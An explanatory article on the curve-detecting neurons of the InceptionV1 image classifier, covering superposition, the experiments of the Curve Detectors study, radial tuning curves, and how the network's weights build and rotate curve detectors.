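# Curve detectors in InceptionV1 and the orientations recovered by sparse autoencoders

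## InceptionV1, its neurons, and superposition

Curve detectors are units in an image-recognition network that respond to curved lines and edges. Each unit responds most strongly to curves that face in one direction. The best-known curve detectors are in InceptionV1, an image classifier published in 2014 by a team led from Google. In 2020, a group at OpenAI described a family of these units and noticed that the network seemed to have none for some directions. In 2024, researchers found responses to some of the missing directions, spread over combinations of units, by using sparse autoencoders, which are models that learn to break a network's internal activity into separate components. This finding is relevant to superposition, the hypothesis that a neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has units.

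### The network up to mixed3b

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, built InceptionV1 for that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and was trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Seven copies combined won the contest, with the right class missing from their top five predictions on 6.67% of the images. For a single copy run once on each image, the error rate was 10.07%.

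The network is 22 layers deep, counting only layers with learned weights. Research on curves mostly concerns the early layers, which interpretability researchers divide into five groups called conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b.

| Layer | Filter size | Grid of positions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 7×7 | 112×112 | 64 |
| conv2d1 | 1×1 | 56×56 | 64 |
| conv2d2 | 3×3 | 56×56 | 192 |
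| mixed3a | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and pooling, side by side | 28×28 | 256 |
| mixed3b | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5 and pooling, side by side | 28×28 | 480 |

That makes 1,056 neurons in all. The grid shrinks partly because conv2d0 moves across the image two pixels at a time. The max-pooling steps after conv2d0 and conv2d2 also shrink it, since each keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and halves the resolution.

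The last two layers have the design that gave the network its name. An Inception layer runs four branches in parallel on the same input and concatenates their outputs. In mixed3b, the 1×1 branch supplies 128 neurons, the 3×3 branch 192, the 5×5 branch 96 and the pooling branch 64, which add up to the 480. Large filters over many channels require many weights, so the 3×3 and 5×5 branches first reduce the number of channels with a 1×1 convolution. In the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, this bottleneck reduces the 256 channels of mixed3a to 32. The branch therefore has about 85,000 weights, whereas a direct 5×5 convolution from 256 channels to 96 would need about 614,000. The 5×5 branch matters most for what follows.

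### Neurons and activation vectors

A convolutional neuron looks at a small window of the layer below, multiplies every value in the window by a weight, and adds up the results. For a neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b the window covers 5 by 5 positions and the 32 bottleneck channels, so 800 values. Its output at position (x, y) is

a(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ w(i, j, c) · r(x+i, y+j, c)),

where r holds the bottleneck values, w the 800 weights and b a constant called the bias. The sum runs over the offsets i and j, each from −2 to 2, and over the channels c. The max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and in InceptionV1 it follows every convolution. A neuron with a ReLU can therefore report how strongly its pattern is present, but every degree of mismatch below zero looks the same to the next layer.

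A neuron in mixed3b applies the same weights at each of the layer's 784 positions. Some authors call the copy at each position a neuron and the whole set a channel. In the work on curve detectors, "neuron" usually means the whole channel, which detects the same pattern anywhere in the image.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* represents a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel. The values of all the channels at one position form an activation vector, which has 480 numbers for mixed3b, or 96 for its 5×5 branch alone. Activation space is the space of all such vectors. Each neuron is one axis of this space, and a combination of neurons in fixed proportions is a direction that need not lie along any axis.

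### Two ways of studying a neuron

The weights alone do not make it obvious what a neuron responds to, and researchers have two standard ways of finding out.

The older and simpler way to study a neuron is to collect dataset examples. Researchers run the network over a large set of photographs, record the neuron's activation on each, and look at the images that produced the highest values. Images with middling values are useful too, because they show what the neuron responds to weakly. But features in photographs are often correlated. If the top images all show birds in flight, the neuron might respond to birds or to blue sky.

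Feature visualisation avoids this problem by generating an image that strongly activates the neuron. As *Feature Visualization* (2017) explains, one starts from random noise, computes how each pixel would have to change to raise the neuron's activation, changes the image slightly in that direction, and repeats. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency noise to which the network responds strongly, so practitioners add them, for instance by shifting, rotating and rescaling the image slightly at each step. Even then, the procedure usually produces one extreme example and may show only one side of what the neuron does. For example, the plain visualisation of one neuron in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b, looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers generated several visualisations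 that differed from one another, some had no eyes, and fur texture seemed the better description. Dataset examples broadly agreed, though they also included a spoon with a texture and colour close to dog fur.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) criticise the visualisations more harshly. They first rigged InceptionV1 by adding a few units, including a small classifier that tells photographs from synthetic images, and could then make the visualisations show whatever they liked, such as the Mona Lisa. When they scrambled the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. This proves little about an unmodified network, so they also tested the original. They fed the visualisation for a class through the network and compared the activations it caused with those caused by photographs of the same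 class. On a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class, the visualisations scored near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers.

It is less clear how much of this applies to a curve detector. The test used visualisations of last-layer units, which are optimised through the whole network, whereas a neuron in mixed3b has only a handful of layers beneath it. But Geirhos and colleagues also raise a more basic objection that applies to neurons at any depth, which is that knowing where a function reaches its maximum tells us very little about its values elsewhere. A neuron that peaks on a curve could still respond at half strength to something unrelated, and its visualisation would look just as clean. They still consider the method useful alongside dataset examples, but for exploring and not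 for confirming. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) cites work by Borowski and colleagues in which dataset examples helped people more than visualisations did, which is evidence that the examples deserve more trust, at least when the aim is to help people.

### Features, circuits and polysemantic neurons

With these tools the OpenAI group set out to take InceptionV1 apart neuron by neuron. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, stated the programme as three claims, which they labelled speculative themselves:

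- Features are the basic units of a neural network, and they correspond to directions in activation space. Often the direction is a single neuron, but it can be a combination.
- Weights connect features into circuits, small parts of the network that carry out an algorithm one can read and check.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

They offered only anecdotal evidence for the third. The first two depend on each other in practice. Every neuron computes a weighted sum of neurons below it, so a human reader can interpret a weight once they understand the neurons at both ends. If one neuron responds to a short arc and another to a circle, a reader can take a positive weight between them at the right offset to mean that circles contain arcs at that position. The group's leading example was the family of curve detectors in mixed3b.

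The programme found neurons with no single meaning. One of them, 4e:55 (channel 55 of layer mixed4e), responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its visualisations show whiskers and shiny bodywork separately, so the neuron is not responding to a feature that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and acknowledged them as a major challenge for their approach. If two neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which cannot be distinguished from the weight alone.

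They also guessed at the cause. In mixed4c they found a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. In the next layer they found no other clean car detector. The weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still tell which one was present, and the network needs one fewer neuron. They called this superposition.

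### Superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them researchers at the AI company Anthropic, gave a fuller account two years later in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, so some feature directions must overlap. The presence of one feature then looks like a faint presence (or absence) of others, which Elhage and colleagues call interference.

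The smallest case that shows the whole mechanism has three features in two dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through it, and it needs only school geometry. Give each feature an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

The layer holds the sum of the arrows, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Reading a feature back means taking the dot product of that sum with the feature's arrow, which is done by multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results. An arrow's dot product is 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others.

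| Strengths of the three features | Vector in the layer | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, at any strength, the interference is negative, the ReLU removes it, and the reading is exactly right. When two are active, each lowers the other's reading by half its own strength. Two equal features therefore both come out at half their true value, and a feature less than half as strong as the other reads as zero. Three equal features cancel to zero, so the layer cannot distinguish this case from one where no features are active.

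The failures in the middle rows differ in kind from the one at the bottom. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use the same three arrows for red, green and blue, and point out that as long as at most two colours are present, the vector still determines how much of each there is. A better decoder than a dot product with a ReLU could recover those amounts. When all three are present, that information is lost. For example, a dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point.

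So the scheme is useful only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Suppose each of the three is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Then two or more are active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000, or roughly one in a hundred of the inputs with any active feature. If each is active on half of inputs, more than half of the inputs with any active feature give a wrong reading.

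Overlaps can be smaller in spaces with more dimensions. For n arrows of length 1 in d dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))), a bound that Ivanitskiy and colleagues build on. For three arrows in the plane, this gives 0.5, as above. For 192 features in the 96 dimensions of the 5×5 branch, twice as many features as neurons, it gives about 0.07, though the largest overlap in a real arrangement may be larger. Some of the overlaps in a crowded space will also be positive, and a ReLU does not remove the interference they cause. A small negative bias before the ReLU removes this interference if it is slight, but also makes the active features read a little low.

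Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn such arrangements through training alone. They trained a small network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Triangles like the one above also appeared in their results.

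A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two features each lie along their own neuron, and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the feature directions alone, which must overlap and still allow the features to be read back. There is still some reason to expect features to line up with neurons. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the axes of activation space special, and Elhage and colleagues argue that this encourages a network to place features along them. Superposition, however, pushes features away from the axes.

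They also acknowledged that it is very unclear what carries over from toy models to real networks. In a toy model, the experimenter chooses the features and can look up the direction of each one. No one has a list of InceptionV1's features, so researchers have to estimate the features and their directions together from the network's activity or weights. Elhage and colleagues gave InceptionV1's curve detectors as their example of neurons that clearly match features one-to-one.

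## Ten curve neurons and how they were tested

Most of the evidence for that one-to-one match comes from one article, *Curve Detectors*, in which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in mixed3b that respond to curves. They ran their most laborious experiments on only one of these neurons, 3b:379.

Curves were a practical choice. Researchers widely agree that the first layers of vision networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted reports of neurons for more complex things such as eyes or cars. A curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. A computer can easily draw curves of any orientation and radius, and mixed3b is close enough to the pixels that researchers can trace every connection back to the image. Finding curve detectors would also be informative because nothing in InceptionV1's training rewards curve detection, so they must have emerged as a by-product.

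Cammarata and colleagues suspected that some of the disagreement came from people meaning different things by "this neuron detects curves", so they separated four claims and offered different evidence for each.

| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Curves make the neuron fire, and not something that merely tends to appear with curves | Feature visualisation, attribution |
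| Generality | The neuron responds to curves of many radii, colours, brightnesses and textures | Drawn curves |
| Purity | The neuron has no meaningful second function | Photographs labelled by hand, attribution |
| Family | The neurons together cover all orientations | Rotated photographs, drawn curves |

### Optimised images

Cammarata and colleagues generated images to make the curve neurons fire as strongly as possible, and got curves every time. They still got curves after adding a term that rewards differences among the images. The same kind of check changed the interpretation of the supposed dog-head neuron in mixed4a.

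The two sides of the curve in the images also had opposite hues, and short lines stuck out from the curve at right angles, a pattern the researchers called combing. They also found combing in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, and had no settled explanation for it. Combing might reflect curves that are common in photographs, such as wheels with spokes and clock faces with marks along the rim, or it might be a side effect of how the weights build a curve detector.

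These images are good evidence for causality, because the procedure only adds what raises the activation. They are much weaker evidence for purity. Geirhos and colleagues formalised their objection to feature visualisation as a theorem. For neural networks in general, knowing a unit's highest and lowest activations and the images that produce them doesn't guarantee that one can correctly predict even whether its response to a new image will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. One therefore has to measure how curve neurons respond between their extremes, though the theorem doesn't show that they behave strangely there.

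### Responses to photographs

Cammarata and colleagues recorded the pre-activation of 3b:379, its value before the ReLU, which also shows whether the neuron was close to firing when it was inactive. The mean across the dataset was about −200, and the neuron fired in 11% of cases. Above zero, the distribution was roughly exponential, so the frequency fell by about the same factor with each equal increase in activation.

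Among random images from different parts of this range, those with the highest activations contained curves like the one in the neuron's visualisation. Images with weakly positive activations contained flawed curves, such as ones that were too flat or slightly off the preferred orientation. Those with activations around zero mostly contained straight lines or no arcs, though some had curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative activations came from curves more than 45 degrees off, so these suppress the neuron more than straight lines do.

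To test this impression, Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. He drew a fixed number of images at random from each band of activation 100 units wide, and put every image into one of four classes:

- **Curve:** the image has a curve across most of its width, in an orientation similar to that of the neuron's visualisation.
- **Imperfect curve:** the image has a similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as an angle that interrupts the arc.
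- **Unrelated:** the image has no curve.
- **Opposing curve:** the image has a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

The four labeled classes occupied clearly different parts of the activation range, and the images that made the neuron fire strongly were reliably curves.

But taking the same number of images from every band hides how rare strong activations are. When the researchers weighted each band by its actual frequency in ImageNet, strong activations were too rare to see on the plot, and most of the images labelled as curves fell in the bands where the neuron fired weakly or not at all.

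This is at least partly an effect of labelling errors in the crowded bands. Suppose a band near zero holds a thousand times as many images as a band near the top. If the labeller calls 2% of the images in the lower band curves, it will seem to contain 20 times as many curves as the upper band, even if every image in the upper band is a curve. A small percentage of mistaken or borderline labels can therefore outweigh all the strong responses. For this reason, Cammarata and colleagues didn't publish a precision-recall curve, which plots the share of a detector's hits that are correct against the share of true cases it finds.

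### Contribution to expected activation

They preferred a measure that takes into account how strongly the neuron fires as well as how often. A neuron's expected activation is its average over the dataset, which is the sum of every activation level multiplied by its probability. Each level contributes its own product to that sum. Cases where the neuron is inactive contribute nothing, and cases where it barely fires contribute little. With the images grouped into bands, the share of a class c such as "curve" is

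share(c) = Σ a(b) · p(b) · f(b, c) / Σ a(b) · p(b),

where both sums run over the bands b, a(b) is the activation in a band, p(b) is how often activations fall in it, and f(b, c) is the fraction of its labelled images that belong to class c. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves together made up 55% of the expected activation of 3b:379.

The argument for the measure is that later neurons multiply an activation by a weight, so an activation of 500 has five times the effect of an activation of 100 through the same connection. Cammarata and colleagues considered the measure conservative because high activations may matter even more than their size suggests, since the max-pooling step directly after mixed3b keeps only the highest values.

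If the activations above zero follow an exact exponential distribution, firings stronger than k times the mean firing strength make up a fraction e^(−k) of all firings but supply a fraction (1 + k)e^(−k) of the expected activation.

| Activations above | Share of all firings | Share of expected activation |
|---|---|---|
| the mean firing strength | 37% | 74% |
| 2 times the mean | 14% | 41% |
| 3 times the mean | 5% | 20% |
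| 5 times the mean | 0.7% | 4% |

The measure gives more weight to strong activations, but about 80% of the total still comes from activations below three times the mean. This probably helps explain why the figure for 3b:379 is 55% and not close to 100%. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng found something similar for neurons more generally. The highest range of activations accounted for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and the inputs that produced lower activations were often very different from those that produced the highest ones. The purity of 3b:379 therefore depends mostly on weak and moderate activations, where the images are also hardest to label.

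The other 45% came from images labelled as unrelated or as opposing curves. Cammarata and colleagues attributed this share to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. To find out what the neuron had responded to in such images, they needed a way to trace an activation back to its causes.

### Attribution to mixed3a

They also wanted this because many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379 show clocks, and a single activation value isn't enough to tell whether the neuron responded to the curved rim or to the clock.

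Attribution divides a neuron's response among the neurons that caused it. The pre-activation of 3b:379 at position (x, y) is, to a good approximation,

z(x, y) = b + Σ W(i, j, k) · h(x+i, y+j, k),

where h holds the activations of the 256 neurons of mixed3a, W the weights that connect them to 3b:379, and b a constant. Because this is a plain sum, each product of a weight and an activation is the contribution of one mixed3a neuron at one position. A positive product pushes 3b:379 towards firing and a negative one inhibits it.

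The formula is approximate because 3b:379 is in the 5×5 branch, which has a ReLU between its bottleneck and its 5×5 convolution. W is the product of the two layers' weights and leaves out that ReLU. Olah and colleagues acknowledge the same simplification in their weight diagrams.

A single response has 5 × 5 × 256 = 6,400 products, too many to read, so Cammarata and colleagues used feature visualisation to combine them into one picture. They generated an image that activates each mixed3a neuron in proportion to the size of its contribution. They ignored the signs of the products so that the picture would also show features that had inhibited the curve neuron.

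The researchers applied this method to images that had activated 3b:379 but that Cammarata had not labelled as curves or imperfect curves. Many of the images showed subtle curves, which Cammarata had found hard to judge. After looking at hundreds of curves, he started seeing afterimages and could no longer tell a faint curve from an illusion. The researchers concluded that 3b:379 seems to be a superhuman curve detector in these cases.

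That conclusion seems too strong. The pictures are optimised images built from the mixed3a neurons that drove the response, and the main inputs to curve detectors are line detectors and simpler curve detectors. If several of these are active in roughly the arrangement that 3b:379 responds to, the picture is likely to look curved even if a careful person would find no curve in the photograph. A second person labelling the same images without knowing which neuron was being studied would have been a more independent check.

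The pictures are more convincing as evidence for causality, since they trace the response to lines and arcs in the image and not to some other property of clocks. Olah and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion about purity from the same work. They accept that curve neurons might respond to a second kind of stimulus, and argue only that it must be rare or cause weaker activations.

### Drawn curves

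Photographs don't come with labels for the orientation and radius of curves, and clear curves are rare in them, so Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves. Neuroscientists often use drawn stimuli, and the experiment was modelled on studies of biological neurons that respond to curves. Pospisil and colleagues (2018) had already tested a convolutional network for tuning to the curvature of boundaries, a property known from neurons in V4, an area of the visual cortex. Cammarata and colleagues present the drawings mainly as evidence for generality, but they also support causality, since a drawn curve has nothing around it, such as a clock face, that could activate the neuron instead.

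They varied the curve's orientation and radius, and plotted the response of 3b:379 to each combination as a heatmap. The strongest responses, up to 24 standard deviations above the neuron's average activation on the dataset, came from curves with an orientation and curvature similar to those in the neuron's visualisation. Olah and colleagues estimate that the mixed3b curve neurons respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels.

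*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) later used the same stimuli and also reported responses in standard deviations, to show how unusual such strong activations are. If a neuron fires in 11% of cases and its activations have an exact exponential tail, an activation 24 standard deviations above the mean would occur in roughly two cases in a million (with the mean and standard deviation both computed after the ReLU). The drawings that excite the neurons most therefore produce activations at the extreme end of the range seen with photographs. Like optimised images, these drawings can't replace the tests on photographs.

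The region of strong responses in the heatmap was triangular. For nearly straight curves, 3b:379 fired only in a narrow range of orientations, and the range widened as the curves became tighter. This is because a tighter curve turns through more directions and so contains more of the orientations that a curve detector could respond to, from none in a straight line to all of them in a full circle.

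A neuron in the 5×5 branch of mixed3b responds to a window of the image 91 pixels wide, given the sizes and strides of the filters below it. An arc that crosses this window symmetrically turns through about 22 degrees if its radius is 240 pixels, 45 degrees if it is 120, and 99 degrees if it is 60. The tightest of these arcs can rotate a good deal and still have some part facing the neuron's preferred direction.

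### Small changes with large effects

The triangle was uneven, with thin wisps where barely perceptible changes in orientation or radius could move the activation by several standard deviations. Cammarata and colleagues described curve detectors as fragile and non-robust, and saw the same problem as early as conv2d1, in the neurons that detect simple oriented edges.

They had varied only two properties of the drawings. The neuron's window contains about 25,000 pixel values, counting the three colours separately, so they expected that someone who changed individual pixels could find much worse cases.

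This weakens the claim of generality but doesn't refute it. The peak response is 24 standard deviations, so a swing of several standard deviations would usually leave the response to a well-aligned curve far above average. But the claim then describes the general trend across many similar curves, and the response to any one drawing could be misleading. Near the edge of the triangle, a small change might determine whether the neuron fires at all.

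### Angles, colour and fill

Curve neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii, and partially to straight edges within a narrow band of orientations, so they might detect any shape with the right orientation rather than curves in particular. Cammarata and colleagues couldn't test every shape, so they tested angles, made of two straight lines that meet at a corner.

The heatmap of responses to angles of varying orientation and size showed two lines of activation instead of a filled triangle. Each line appeared where one arm of the angle was tangent to the neuron's preferred curve. The response was strongest where the two lines met, where the angle as a whole most resembled that curve.

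They then replaced the angle with a series of increasingly rounded shapes, ending in a smooth arc. The peak response grew with every step, and the space between the two lines gradually filled in to form the triangle. This is strong evidence against the suspicion, since an angle activates the neuron to the extent that it resembles the preferred curve. Olah and colleagues also report that curve detectors don't fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.

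The researchers also varied the colour of the drawings and whether the shapes were filled in. These changes made little difference, which matched what they had seen in photographs. This is compatible with the opposite hues in the optimised images, because those images show what produces the maximum response. A neuron could respond to curves of any colour and still respond slightly more when the two sides of the curve differ in hue.

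Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used drawn curves in a follow-up article, *Curve Circuits*, to compare the natural neurons with artificial ones whose weights they had set by hand. The artificial neurons gave approximately the same responses across a range of radii and orientations.

### Rotation and the radial tuning curve

The fourth claim concerns the ten neurons as a family. To test it, Cammarata and colleagues rotated photographs that activate curve neurons and recorded how the ten neurons' responses changed. Each neuron's response formed a bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started. Because a photograph's content stays the same as it turns, this shows that the neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing.

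If the ten neurons were evenly spaced, neighbours would be 36 degrees apart. The photographs suggest that a neuron stops firing about 45 degrees from its preferred orientation, so it would cover roughly 90 degrees, and two or three neurons would respond to any given curve.

Heatmaps are too bulky for comparing a whole family, so the researchers introduced the radial tuning curve. This is a plot in polar coordinates, in which the angle is the orientation of the drawn curve and the distance from the centre is the strength of the response. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives a step-by-step recipe, which its authors applied to vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches:

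1. Draw curves with many different angles and curvatures.
2. For each image, record the highest activation of the feature across all patches.
3. For each angle, keep the highest of these values among the images that share it.
4. Plot the result against the angle.

In a convolutional network, the positions in the grid take the place of the patches. The plotted distance is then

R(θ) = max a(θ, r, x, y),

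where a is the neuron's activation at position (x, y) for a drawn curve with orientation θ and radius r, and the maximum runs over all radii and positions.

A good curve detector produces a single petal that points towards the neuron's preferred orientation. The petal's width shows how selective the neuron is. A neuron that responded equally to every orientation would produce a circle around the centre. A second, smaller petal on the opposite side means the neuron also responds weakly to curves facing the other way, as curve neurons in earlier layers do. The ten neurons in mixed3b have no second petal.

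These plots can mislead readers in two ways. If each point is a maximum over many radii, the plot can't show which radius produced the response, and it smooths out the wisps in the heatmap. A petal twice as long with the same angular width covers four times the area, so strong neurons can look more dominant than they are.

Later work supports the finding that each neuron responds to its own range of orientations. Gorton repeated the test on drawn curves, and so did Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata. Their paper, *Structuring Sparsity*, describes each neuron as firing for a narrow wedge of orientations. The claim that the ten neurons together cover all orientations is less well supported, because their petals leave visible gaps, two of them large.

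## Curve neurons across four layers and the weights that build them

Four consecutive layers of InceptionV1 contain curve neurons: conv2d2, mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a. When the OpenAI group tested each layer with drawn curves, the radial tuning curves became cleaner up to mixed3b. In mixed4a the neurons were no longer simple curve detectors.

### From small curves to cups and pans

Conv2d2 has two types of curve neuron. Concentric curve neurons respond to small curves, and respond more strongly to several nested curves of increasing radius that face the same way. The group believed that this preference helps later curve neurons respond to curves with a wide range of radii. Combed edge neurons respond to a line with several lines sticking out of it at right angles. They also respond to curves, and contribute to later curve neurons and to the combing in those neurons' optimised images.

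On a radial tuning curve, these neurons have a main petal and a weaker one 180 degrees away, which the group called an echo. The geometry of an arc suggests a reason for it. An arch (∩) and a bowl (∪) are both level in the middle and separate only towards their ends, and in a narrow window they barely separate at all. If an arc of radius r crosses a window of width w, its middle stands off the straight line between its ends by

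r − √(r² − w²/4).

The table applies this to an arc with a radius of 60 pixels, about the size that the mixed3b neurons respond to. The window widths follow from the sizes and strides of the filters.

| Layer | Widest window (pixels) | Bend of the arc (pixels) | Curve neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | 19 | 0.8 | Concentric curves and combed edges, with echoes |
| mixed3a | 59 | 7.8 | Plain curves, with echoes |
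| mixed3b | 91 | 21 | Plain curves, without echoes |
| mixed4a | 171 | The whole circle fits | Curves that belong to objects |

Such an arc bends by no more than a pixel within a conv2d2 neuron's window. Tighter curves bend more, by 2.4 pixels at a radius of 20, but an arch and a bowl of that size still overlap near the middle. A curve turned by 90 degrees is vertical in the middle instead of horizontal, which would explain why the second petal appears only on the opposite side.

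The first curve neurons without a preference for nested curves appear in mixed3a. They resemble the ten curve neurons in mixed3b in many ways, but unlike those neurons, they still have echoes.

In mixed4a, neurons respond to complex shapes such as spirals, and for the first time to three-dimensional geometry. Several still respond to curves, but the researchers preferred to describe these as detectors of particular objects. For example, when tested on drawn curves, 4a:406 looks like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling extra responses at two other angles, but its dataset examples show the tops of cups and pans, seen from an angle. A round rim seen at a slant is an ellipse, which contains arcs facing in every direction, so some response at other angles is unsurprising. The researchers preferred to call 4a:406 a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, and acknowledged that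 whether to describe a neuron in this layer by a shape or an object is a judgement call. Tests with drawn curves can measure how a neuron's response depends on orientation and radius, but can't reveal a preference for something the drawings leave out.

Other neurons in mixed4a take the mixed3b curve neurons as inputs. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) shows curve neurons combining into detectors of large circles and of "evolutes", the paper's name for curves that face away from a common centre. Earlier in the network, conv2d2 curve neurons combine in the same way into detectors of small circles in mixed3a. This is further evidence that the neurons detect curves, because inputs that responded to something else would be of little use for detecting circles.

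### How the weights compute a curve

The computation takes five layers. Most neurons in conv2d0 detect either colour contrasts or edges. The edge detectors are roughly Gabor filters, small patterns of parallel light and dark stripes that match an edge at one orientation and offset. They usually come in pairs, with one filter the negative of the other. Some neurons in conv2d1 add the responses of both filters in a pair, so they respond to an edge whichever side is darker. Conv2d2 combines these edges into tiny curves and longer lines, and about a quarter of its neurons detect lines. Mixed3a has neurons that detect larger curves, and mixed3b builds its curve neurons mainly from earlier lines and curves.

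The weights follow a similar pattern at each stage. A neuron that prefers a certain shape receives positive weights from detectors of edges, lines or smaller curves at the positions where their orientation matches the shape's tangent. Suppose a neuron in mixed3b prefers an arch with a radius of 60 pixels. Its 5×5 filter covers positions that are 8 pixels apart. From left to right, the arch rises at about 15 degrees in the first column, is level in the middle column, and falls at about 15 degrees in the last column. Line detectors with the matching slope should therefore excite the neuron in each of these columns.

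A bowl has the two outer slopes of an arch swapped, and the middle is level in both. Line detectors can therefore distinguish an arch from a bowl only near the edges of the filter, where their slopes differ by 30 degrees. The curve neurons in mixed3a have windows wide enough for the arc to bend visibly, so they give some information about which way the arc faces at every position.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues examined the weights between these two sets of curve neurons. When the earlier and later neurons prefer the same orientation, the strong positive weights in the 5×5 grid form a curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. They interpret this as detection of "tangent curves", smaller curves that run in the same direction as the later neuron's preferred arc at each point along it. When the two orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are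 often stronger on the side of the arc where the earlier neuron fits better. When the orientations are opposite, the earlier neuron inhibits the later one at every point along the arc.

This inhibition probably removes the echoes. Suppose that a mixed3a neuron for arches responds with strength 1 to an arch and with strength e to a bowl, where e is its echo, and that a second neuron for bowls does the reverse. A later neuron adds the first response and subtracts k times the second:

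- For an arch, the result is 1 − ke.
- For a bowl, the result is e − k.

The ReLU sets the response to the bowl to zero when k is at least e. Removing a weak echo this way only slightly reduces the response to the arch. For example, if the echo e and k are both 0.3, the response to the arch falls from 1 to 0.91.

A negative bias could also hide a weak echo, but it would lower the neuron's pre-activation by the same amount for every image. In the tests on photographs, opposing curves suppressed 3b:379 more than straight lines did, which inhibition by opposing curves predicts and a bias alone does not.

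The weights may also explain combing. A line or curve detector has to distinguish a single strong line from a texture of many parallel lines, and curve neurons seem to do this partly through weak inhibition from lines that run alongside the arc. The OpenAI group suggested that excitation from perpendicular lines might be a convenient way to get a similar effect. If parallel lines inhibit a detector of perpendicular lines, the curve neuron loses excitation from that detector. This loss is limited because the detector's activation can't fall below zero. Under this hypothesis, the short lines in the optimised images are only a side effect. The group also hypothesised that combing helps to detect fur.

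All of these findings come from weight diagrams, many of which show products of successive layers' weights, like the W in the attribution formula. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) calls these products expanded weights. They let researchers skip the bottleneck layers, whose few neurons are often polysemantic, but they can mislead. The neuron mixed3b:345 detects boundaries between objects, partly by responding to a change between fine and coarse detail in either direction. Some neurons two layers below strongly affect this response, exciting it in some images and inhibiting it in others. These effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the neurons appear to have almost no influence.

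The step from mixed3a to mixed3b skips only one ReLU, in the bottleneck, but the diagrams might still overstate inhibition there. An early neuron can inhibit a curve neuron by lowering a bottleneck value that would otherwise excite it. Once that value reaches zero, lowering it further has no effect, but inhibition calculated from the expanded weight would keep growing.

A second limitation is that researchers mostly look at the largest weights, because there are too many small ones to inspect. Voss and colleagues say they don't know how much the small weights matter, but they take polysemantic neurons as evidence that these weights could matter a great deal. Olah and colleagues found no sign of another cause of firing in the curve circuit, but they too left many small weights unexplained.

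### Weights that rotate

Suppose that the ten curve neurons were exact copies of one another, spaced 36 degrees apart. Rotating an image by 36 degrees around some point would then leave the ten response values at that point unchanged, except that each value would move to the next neuron. This property is called equivariance. Olah and colleagues use the standard definition,

f(g·x) = g·f(x),

where x is the image, f(x) is the list of ten responses at one position, and g is a rotation by a multiple of 36 degrees. On the left, g rotates the image. On the right, it shifts the responses along the list. The actual neurons satisfy the equation only approximately.

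The weights have a matching symmetry. Let W(a→b, p) be the weight from an earlier neuron a, at offset p in the filter, to a later neuron b. Let T(a) be the neuron that detects a rotated version of what a detects, and let Rp be the offset p after the same rotation. The weights are symmetric if

W(T(a)→T(b), Rp) = W(a→b, p).

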